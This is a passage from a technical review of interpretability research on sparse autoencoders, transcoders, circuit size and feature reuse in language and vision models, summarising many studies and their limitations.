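All the models that train their features for a sparse readout do much better than the dense network, while a sparse readout on unchanged features barely helps. Reuse does not seem to be the main reason, because PIP-Net gets most of the improvement with far more class-specific features. Its detectors can evidently ignore the background without being shared much between species. The test also recombines birds with backgrounds but leaves the birds intact, so it cannot show whether a red-eye feature would recognise a red eye on a species that never had one in training.

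## Sparse features extracted from trained networks

Researchers more often look for sparse features in networks that weren't trained to be sparse. They freeze a trained network, record the activations of one layer, and fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to them. If the SAE's latents respond to parts that many classes share, then the layer can be described sparsely in terms of shared parts. But sparsity can't be the reason the network learned those parts, because only the SAE is sparse.

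SAEs can still test a narrower version of the claim. Researchers can vary the number of latents or L0 while keeping the network and data the same, and see how each setting affects the generality of the latents.

### Larger dictionaries for the same network

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Each SAE had twice as many latents as the one before, from 768 up to 98,304. From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 stayed between 42 and 44, so these SAEs differ mainly in size. The average latent is active on about one token in 72 in the SAE with 3,072 latents, and on about one in 2,200 in the largest. Latents in a larger SAE therefore have to respond to rarer things on average.

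To find out what the additional latents represent, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per active latent, so a researcher can add a single term and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the SAE now represents the same information twice, and they call the added latent a reconstruction latent because it can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

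The latents were sorted by cosine similarity because testing every combination would have taken too long. A latent counted as novel if its vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest vectors in the smallest SAE have a similarity of about 0.3. Adding the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

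Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0. Some of these latents were finer versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE. Others were similar to several of its latents, as a latent for "blue square" would be similar to those for "blue" and "square". If the two parts are at right angles and have equal weight, the combination's similarity to each is 0.71, just above the threshold. With three such parts, the similarity is 0.58, so the combination falls below the threshold and would be classified as novel. The method may therefore undercount combinations.

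Leask and colleagues then tried to split specific latents into simpler ones. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the vectors of another SAE's 49,152 latents instead of on the network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to describe each vector.

| Latent | Meta-latents that describe it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
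| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Each meta-latent helps describe about 85 latents on average (49,152 × 4 ÷ 2,304). This average follows from the chosen settings, just as average reuse does in a classifier with a fixed pool of features, so it is not a finding about GPT-2. The evidence that the meta-latents mean something comes from a test in which GPT-4o-mini used explanations of a latent's meta-latents to pick that latent out of five. It was right in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

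However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the vectors, so a large part of the specific latents is not a sum of these shared pieces. Some pieces are associations rather than parts, such as Californian cities for Android. The capital E in "Einstein" is consistent with absorption, in which a latent for one word takes over the direction for its first letter.

The meta-latents closely resembled those of the 3,072-latent SAE that Leask and colleagues had trained directly on GPT-2's activations. The same layer can therefore be described in fairly general units or in more specific units that partly combine them. L0 is 42.4 in both SAEs, so the smaller number of latents, not a difference in sparsity, must have produced the more general units.

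Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size suits every purpose. When they used single latents to detect known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, in eight text datasets, the effect of dictionary size differed between datasets. They studied only two language models and did not include the largest SAEs that others have trained.

### Latents that are active together

In a compositional code, latents should be active in varying combinations. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such combinations in two language models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token and compared this with p(i) × p(j), the rate expected if the two were independent. Many pairs occurred together much less often than expected, but some did so more often. They grouped latents into clusters by linking pairs with a high Jaccard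 overlap.

One cluster of latents in Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. A central latent is active for all of these expressions, and other latents represent "one of", "some of" and "all of". Expressions with meanings in between activate two of these latents at different strengths. For "many of", the "some of" latent is stronger, while for "almost all of", the "all of" latent is stronger. The cluster can therefore represent more quantities than it has latents.

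That SAE had an L0 of about 80. In another SAE for the same layer, with an L0 of 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster that separated the expressions much more sharply, which suggests a less compositional code. This is only one comparison, but it goes against the claim that sparser activity leads to more reuse.

The latents for days of the week show how easily a researcher can miss reuse. One layer of GPT-2 has a latent for each day and an eighth that is active alongside any of them when the token has no space before the day's name. This eighth latent is most active on "Tuesday", so a researcher who looked only at its strongest examples would mistake it for a second Tuesday latent and call it class-specific.

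Clusters became smaller and less common as the SAEs grew. Some decline in joint activity is unavoidable, because the number of active latents per token levelled off at around 30 while the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples each time the SAE doubles in size. But pairs that were active together more often than expected also became less common, which fits the finding that larger dictionaries contain more ready-made combinations. Clarke and colleagues found their examples by inspecting selected clusters by eye, so the examples show that SAEs can learn compositional codes but don't establish how often they do.

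Latents that are active together also do not always form a meaningful combination. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens on which two latents of a Gemma-2-2B SAE are both active. For 31% of the pairs, they found a rule that described these tokens well. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs about sorting were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs had no recognisable joint meaning despite an 18-fold rate of co-activation.

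### Do the latents for two properties add up?

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests composition more directly. It defines an input's signature as the set of latents the input activates. If latents stand for separate properties, the signature of a red square should be the union of the signatures for "red" and "square". A latent that responds only to red squares breaks this rule because it is in neither property's signature.

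They first ran this test on artificial data with 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions. The features' directions were as close to right angles as possible, and each feature was present in 20% of inputs, independently of the others. After training SAEs with an L1 penalty and between 8 and 100 latents, they presented features singly and in pairs. They then compared each pair's signature with the expected union using three measures:

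- Jaccard overlap
- Recall, the share of expected latents that stay active
- Precision, the share of active latents that were expected

All three measures were typically between 0.8 and 1. The largest deviations occurred with 10 features and few latents, where the SAEs failed to activate some expected latents but rarely activated unexpected ones.

This result is much better than the one from the toy model of Anders and colleagues, where SAEs mostly learned pairs of features, but the conditions were also more favourable. The 100 features form 4,950 pairs, far more than the 100 latents, and the average input contains 20 features. The features were also independent, so there were no general and specific features for absorption to affect.

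In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions, signatures added up poorly when there were far fewer latents than features, and well once the two numbers were similar. With 5,000 features, somewhat fewer latents than features were enough. Bolik and colleagues warn that a very small SAE can also score well trivially, because most inputs may activate the same few latents.

For real language models, they compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that were active on "shovel" in the first sentence should remain active on it in the second. They built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each and measured

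lost-latent rate = latents active on the noun only without adjectives ÷ all latents active on the noun without adjectives

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The pattern was broadly similar in models of different sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, and in several types of SAE. The rate measures only half of the union rule, because it does not count whether the latents for "yellow" appeared.

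SAEs with a fixed number of active latents cannot satisfy the union rule. Suppose a Top-K SAE always has 32 active latents. If the adjective adds eight new latents to the noun's signature, eight of the original 32 (25%) must turn off. A compositional code needs more active units for inputs with more properties, and a fixed limit on activity conflicts with this.

But a fixed limit can't fully explain the losses, because SAEs without one also lost latents. Bolik and colleagues traced the losses in one small model, Gemma 3 270M. In its middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80% of them were close to their activation threshold on the noun, so nothing was strongly suppressing them. Absorption probably isn't the main cause either, since Matryoshka SAEs, whose training reduces absorption, showed similar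 losses.

Some of the losses may also be correct. A latent for "a noun directly after an article" should switch off when an adjective comes between the two. The lost-latent rate counts this as a failure, although the SAE has represented the change in context accurately.

Bolik and colleagues also tested whether members of a category share latents. They grouped words from categories such as "bird" by the overlap of their signatures, which recovered the human categories no better than grouping by the cosine similarity of the model's dense activations. Within a category, the overlap between a member's signature and that of the category's name was essentially unrelated to how typical of the category people consider that member. Two words can evidently share latents without sharing the properties that matter most to people.

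### Latents shared by classes of images

The largest count of shared latents across image classes comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. The researchers fitted an SAE to each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a large image model, and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes activated each latent. They compared these classes with the groups in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings, using a measure called ontological coverage:

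coverage = classes that activate the latent ÷ ImageNet classes in the smallest WordNet group that contains them all

A latent that is active on every whale class and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on submarines, the smallest group that contains all its classes becomes very large, and its coverage falls almost to zero.

At layer 24, most latents were active either on a single class or on many dissimilar classes. At layer 36, 90 latents matched a complete group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 latents had coverage above 0.99. Only six of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's own 61,440 units did.

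In these results, SAE latents matched groups of classes far more often than chance would predict, although only about one latent in 1,000 matched a group this closely. The results are weaker evidence about shared parts. A latent for whales represents a general category, whereas a latent for stripes would score badly because stripes appear on dissimilar classes. The many latents that were active on dissimilar classes could include textures and parts as well as polysemantic latents.

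Individual examples suggest that latents for shared parts exist. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one latent that responds mainly to gull-like classes and another that responds to a feature of the head and throat in more varied classes. Lim and colleagues found a latent for hockey and skating. In a dataset of food photographs, the images that activated it most strongly included one with a hockey game in the background. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common such latents are.

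A small number of latents per class is not evidence that classes share latents either. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied directions in a vision-language model that represent the difference between ImageNet classes. Adding such a direction to the model's activations steers it from one class towards another. Combinations of as few as 20 SAE latents worked about as well as the original directions. But the latents with positive weights were active on images of one class and those with negative weights on images of the other, so many of them may be specific to a class or a small group of classes.

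### Eight latents in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a small study, examines individual latents more closely. Sharma trained a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737, with 92.2% accuracy. An SAE with 8,192 latents was then fitted to the activations of the classifier's last feature layer, which divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The table describes the eight latents Sharma studied in detail and gives the share of the 50 patches that most strongly activated each latent that came from its most common aircraft family.

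| Main pattern | Most common family | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (housings under the wing) | A330 | 36% |
| Windows on airliners | Boeing 737 | 78% |
| Cockpit area of old warplanes | DHC-1 | 78% |
| Windows on business jets | Gulfstream | 90% |
| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82 | 98% |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 | 100% |
| Rear landing gear strut | Dash 8 | 100% |
| Wing and areas near the engines | Boeing 747 | 100% |

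The latent for flap track fairings comes closest to representing a shared part, although it also responds to various regions of the fuselage. By contrast, every aircraft in the dataset has landing gear, but one latent represents it for the Boeing 737 and another for the Dash 8. Windows also have separate latents for airliners and business jets. A latent that can be described as a part may therefore still be largely specific to one class.

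The shares may exaggerate this, because they cover only the 50 strongest patches. The 737 latent could also respond more weakly to the landing gear of other aircraft. Most of the eight latents also respond to neighbouring structures, such as engines.

Sharma tested whether the classifier depends on these latents. Blurring the 3-by-3 block of patches around a latent's strongest response changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. Setting the latent to zero everywhere in the image never changed the prediction. The latents therefore mark regions that matter to the classifier, but its prediction does not depend on any single latent.

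The study covers one classifier, one dataset and one SAE. Sharma chose the eight latents by hand because they were easy to interpret and covered a variety of parts, so the table cannot show what proportion of the 8,192 latents are shared between families.

### One latent or several for each class

How many latents a class needs also depends on the rule that decides when a latent is active. Zhang and colleagues explain this geometrically, treating each input as a point in space. A ReLU latent i is active wherever its score is positive:

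w_i · x + b_i > 0

Here x is the input, and w_i and b_i are the latent's weights and bias. The condition holds for every input on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other latents. One ReLU latent can therefore pick out a class only if a flat boundary separates that class from all the others. A class surrounded by others needs several latents, each excluding the neighbours on one side. Even this works only if no inputs from other classes lie within the class's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the whole class.

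In a Top-K SAE, a latent also has to be among the k highest scores. If k is 1, latent i has to beat every other latent j:

(w_i − w_j) · x + (b_i − b_j) > 0

Each competing latent adds another flat boundary, and together these boundaries can enclose a surrounded class. For larger k, the latent stays active when up to k − 1 others have larger values, so its active region can consist of several separate pieces.

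Zhang and colleagues tested both types on 15 concepts: the ten classes of Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and the one- to five-star ratings of Yelp reviews. They ranked the latents by how well each matched a concept, then counted the concept as present only if the best N latents were all active. For the tench, a fish, requiring five ReLU latents raised the F1 score from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star reviews, requiring three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

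With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several latents. Across both ReLU and Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K latent. An explanation with one Top-K latent is shorter but not necessarily simpler, because whether that latent is active depends on the scores of the other latents. This makes explanation sizes hard to compare between SAEs with different activation rules.

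*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that the type of SAE affects how class-specific its latents are. In an SAE called SpaDE, single latents perfectly identified four Imagenette classes, including the tench and the French horn. Latents were widely active together across classes in ReLU and Top-K SAEs for the same image model, but only for certain pairs in SpaDE.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments run against the simple claim that sparsity makes networks reuse features across classes. The best number of latents per concept rose with L0, with an average rank correlation between 0.76 and 0.82. In sparse SAEs, adding a second latent typically lowered the score, perhaps because each latent covered a different portion of the class. In denser SAEs, concepts more often needed a combination of broad latents. At similar L0, larger ReLU SAEs also tended to need fewer latents per concept, so more latents,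 like more sparsity, went with more specific units.

The broad latents in the denser SAEs may not necessarily represent parts that a person could name. A polysemantic latent can help separate several classes without having a single meaning. Zhang and colleagues also did not count how many classes use each latent, so the greater reuse in denser SAEs is an inference from the need to combine latents.

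One experiment tested whether an SAE's latents are useful for a new class by training the SAE on nine classes and leaving out the tench. Combinations of the latents could still partly detect the tench. The class was new only to the SAE, since the image model that supplied the activations was already trained. The result suggests that the SAE's latents can be recombined to describe a new class, but the image model may have learned the necessary features without any sparsity.

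## Explanation size inside language models

A language model predicts the next token instead of choosing among image classes, so researchers study it through tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They measure explanation size by the size of a circuit rather than the number of features per class, which is the measure for classifiers. A circuit is a small set of units, with the links between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task to a chosen accuracy.

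Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The hidden units of an MLP layer are called neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model, has about 459,000 neurons in total.

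### Finding a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The preference m is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. Their search has four steps:

- Run the model on both sentences and record how much each neuron's activation changes.
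- Multiply that change by the gradient of m, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the preference.
- Keep the k neurons with the highest estimates.
- Fix all the other neurons at their average activation (mean ablation) and measure m again.

Two scores then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(none)] ÷ [m(full model) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(none)] ÷ [m(full model) − m(none)]

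Here m(none) is the preference that remains when every neuron is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 and m(none) is 0. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6 and the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1.

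Adding neurons usually raises faithfulness, so a circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing how faithful the circuit is. This search scores neurons one at a time, so it may not find the smallest possible circuit.

### Neurons against SAE latents

A circuit's size can depend even more on the choice of unit than on the accuracy required. Arora and colleagues tested several kinds of unit on Llama 3.1 8B, using four versions of the agreement task, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For the same model and behaviour, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP layers' outputs. Each neuron writes to many output dimensions, so a contribution concentrated in a few neurons is spread over many of those dimensions.

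Earlier comparisons had set SAE latents against the outputs, which made it seem that explanations needed far fewer SAE latents than units of the model itself. Arora and colleagues closed most of this gap by using neurons instead. They closed the rest with a better way of estimating contributions, in which linear approximations replace the model's non-linear steps before the gradient is computed. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAE latents did no better.

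The SAE circuits had one advantage in this comparison, because they could include the SAE's reconstruction error (everything the latents fail to capture) as a node. Such a node can replace many others without explaining anything.

Llama has small circuits even though its training didn't penalise active neurons, so a network doesn't need such a penalty to have them. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may favour sparse neurons even without one, for example by sending each token through only some of the model's MLP units.

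Two hundred neurons are still hard for a person to understand, and the circuit has many more links than neurons. When Arora and colleagues also removed links, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 links for a faithfulness above 80%, even though the task was only to choose between two verb forms.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the neurons represent. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

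This looks like a compositional code. The "say a capital" neuron works for many states, while the "Texas" neurons specify the state. But the 23 neurons are a hand-picked 9% of the circuit, so the example doesn't show how much of the circuit works this way.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input rather than reconstructing its own input. It does this with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it as a sparse replacement for the layer when they trace circuits.

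Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked how many of these features are copies of neurons the model already has. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron. The table uses a threshold of 0.7 and gives averages over the second half of each model's layers, for six of the 13 public transcoders they examined.

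| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 34% |

In seven of the 13 transcoders, neuron features made up more than half of the active features in these layers. They are a much smaller part of the dictionary, but they are active far more often than other features. Most neurons also have a matching feature. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of the neurons wrote in nearly the same direction as a feature in a transcoder with about 32,000 features. In a transcoder with 256,000 features, the share was 93%.

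In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the typical feature that copied a neuron was active about a third as often as the neuron itself, even though Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 strongest on a token. The feature therefore probably covers only some of the neuron's contexts, which could remove unrelated meanings but also genuine reuse.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that most of the features transcoders learn reliably are neuron features. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and looked for features found in both. With 32,000 features, 78% of the recurring ones were neuron features. The share fell to 48% with a million features. Under another training method, at most a fifth of about 67,000 recurring features were neuron features, so the argument depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

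### Merging several neurons into one node

Earlier researchers had found that transcoder circuits are smaller than neuron circuits of the same quality. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison on 30 short prompts, one family of transcoders did better than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token, but another did not.

They suggest that where transcoder circuits are smaller, the reason could be that one transcoder feature merges several neurons. Their example is a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in one layer respond to the word, and none of them stands for red alone:

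- One responds to "red" and to "transparent".
- One responds to various colour words.
- One responds to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

A transcoder for the same layer had features whose strongest responses were all to "red". The output direction of one of these features had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons, and 0.73 with the best single neuron. The largest weights in the sum were for the "red or transparent" neuron (0.68) and the colour neuron (0.38).

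If one such feature replaces several neurons, the circuit becomes smaller and easier to read. But the merged feature is specific to red, while the colour neuron was useful for other colours too. Replacing "red" and "square" units with a "red square" unit involves the same trade-off. Here, merging also helps by removing the unrelated meaning "transparent".

The example supports merging better than it supports smaller circuits. The transcoder circuit had three features for "red" at this layer, so it had as many nodes as there were neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski present the example as preliminary evidence and call for a broader study.

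### Transformers with sparse weights

Training can also make circuits smaller. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

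They then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. A training procedure learned which nodes to switch off, minimising both task errors and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were switched off stayed at their average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

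On average, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit that matches a string's closing quotation mark to its opening one has 12 nodes and nine links. One neuron detects either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

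Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of links, meaning non-zero weights between nodes. This measure favours models with sparse weights. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has up to 100 links, while a model in which one in ten weights is non-zero has about ten. A 16-fold reduction in links therefore doesn't imply a 16-fold reduction in nodes.

At a fixed model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

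### Sparse weights or sparse activity

These models also mildly limit activity, with about one in four activations non-zero at each node. Because the weights are sparse, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. The weights therefore work like a sparse readout in every layer, and they make the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

The effects of the two limits are hard to separate. As Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, activity in the residual stream also became sparser, although they set no direct limit on it. Some of the benefit of sparse weights may therefore come from sparser activity. This is still mainly a result about weights, because the limit on weights (one in 1,000) was much stricter than the limit on activations (one in four).

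A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An explanation that fits a weight's role in one task may therefore be incomplete.

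### Small circuits that mislead

A forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories and counted nodes instead of links. In two of three tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. In the third, only two of the weight-sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

The replication also showed that circuit size depends heavily on the ablation method. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name needed about ten nodes when the other nodes were set to zero, but about 100 when they were set to their averages.

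More worryingly, the search also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate, although the full model had no reason to have learned the task. Removing many nodes changes what the remaining ones do, and a search that rewards only accuracy and small size can exploit this. In one circuit, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

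These results don't refute the 16-fold figure. The nonsense circuit came from setting nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. They also found that removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The post criticises the search for circuits and leaves open whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand. Its author expects methods that rank units by estimated contribution, as Arora and colleagues do, to be more faithful because they don't optimise directly for accuracy, but did not test this.

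### Neurons shared by related concepts

None of the circuit sizes above measures reuse. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked at it more directly by describing MLP activity as a sum of neuron groups:

A ≈ Z × Y

The matrix A contains the activations of all neurons on many tokens. Each column of Z is a feature, defined as a weighted group of neurons, and Y gives the strength of each feature on each token. The strengths cannot be negative, but the weights in Z can, which makes this a looser version of the non-negative factorisation that finds parts in images. To keep the groups small, Shafran and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero.

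That limit applies to the number of neurons in a feature, which is the same for every input. The limit is therefore closer to a sparse readout than to sparse activity. The language model was trained without it.

Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and that each day also has neurons exclusive to it. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days. Randomly chosen features overlapped little with the day features, so the sharing is not just a result of features having large groups of neurons.

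To test what the neurons do, one experiment gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that" and amplified one group of neurons at a time. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. In one of the two exceptions, amplifying the Saturday neurons slightly raised the score of "Sunday".

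This is good evidence for shared parts, since the model names a day by combining a general component with a specific one. It also suggests why one latent in a small SAE can correspond to several more specific latents in a larger one. The specific latents may reflect real combinations of neurons rather than a by-product of the SAE's training. When Shafran and colleagues applied the factorisation repeatedly with fewer and fewer features, the days merged into broader features such as the middle of the week and then days in general, much as features are more general in small SAE dictionaries. They tested fewer than 500 features at a time, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds at the scale of modern SAEs.

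### Circuit parts shared by tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) is the only one of these studies that counts shared parts between whole circuits. It compared the circuits for two tasks, one about completing a sentence with the right person's name and one about the colours of objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention layer, each with its own way of determining which tokens to read.

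The researchers chose the two tasks because they suspected that both needed a similar process, so the figure is not an estimate for tasks in general. Heads are also much larger than neurons. Two tasks could use the same head but different channels within it, and a count of neurons or channels would then show less reuse. Still, the result shows that an ordinary model can reuse parts extensively even when its activity is not limited.

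### Do small circuits go together with reuse?

The size of circuits doesn't determine how much they share, just as the number of features per class doesn't determine how much classes share in a classifier. If 20 tasks each have a circuit of 12 units, the circuits could contain 240 different units, each used once, or 60 units that each serve four tasks.

The studies of circuit size by Arora, Gao and their colleagues don't report the number of distinct units across tasks, so they cannot show that smaller circuits share more. In the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 links to the rest of the network and use nine of them for this task. The other 32 may serve other behaviour, but this is only weak evidence of reuse. The clearest cases of reuse, the weekday neurons and the shared attention heads, come from models trained without a sparsity limit. If transcoders make circuits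 smaller by merging neurons, the smaller circuits may have fewer shared parts.

Gao and colleagues have published the pruned circuits for their sparse models. If those circuits are faithful, counting how many of the 20 tasks use each node at several levels of weight sparsity would test the connection directly.
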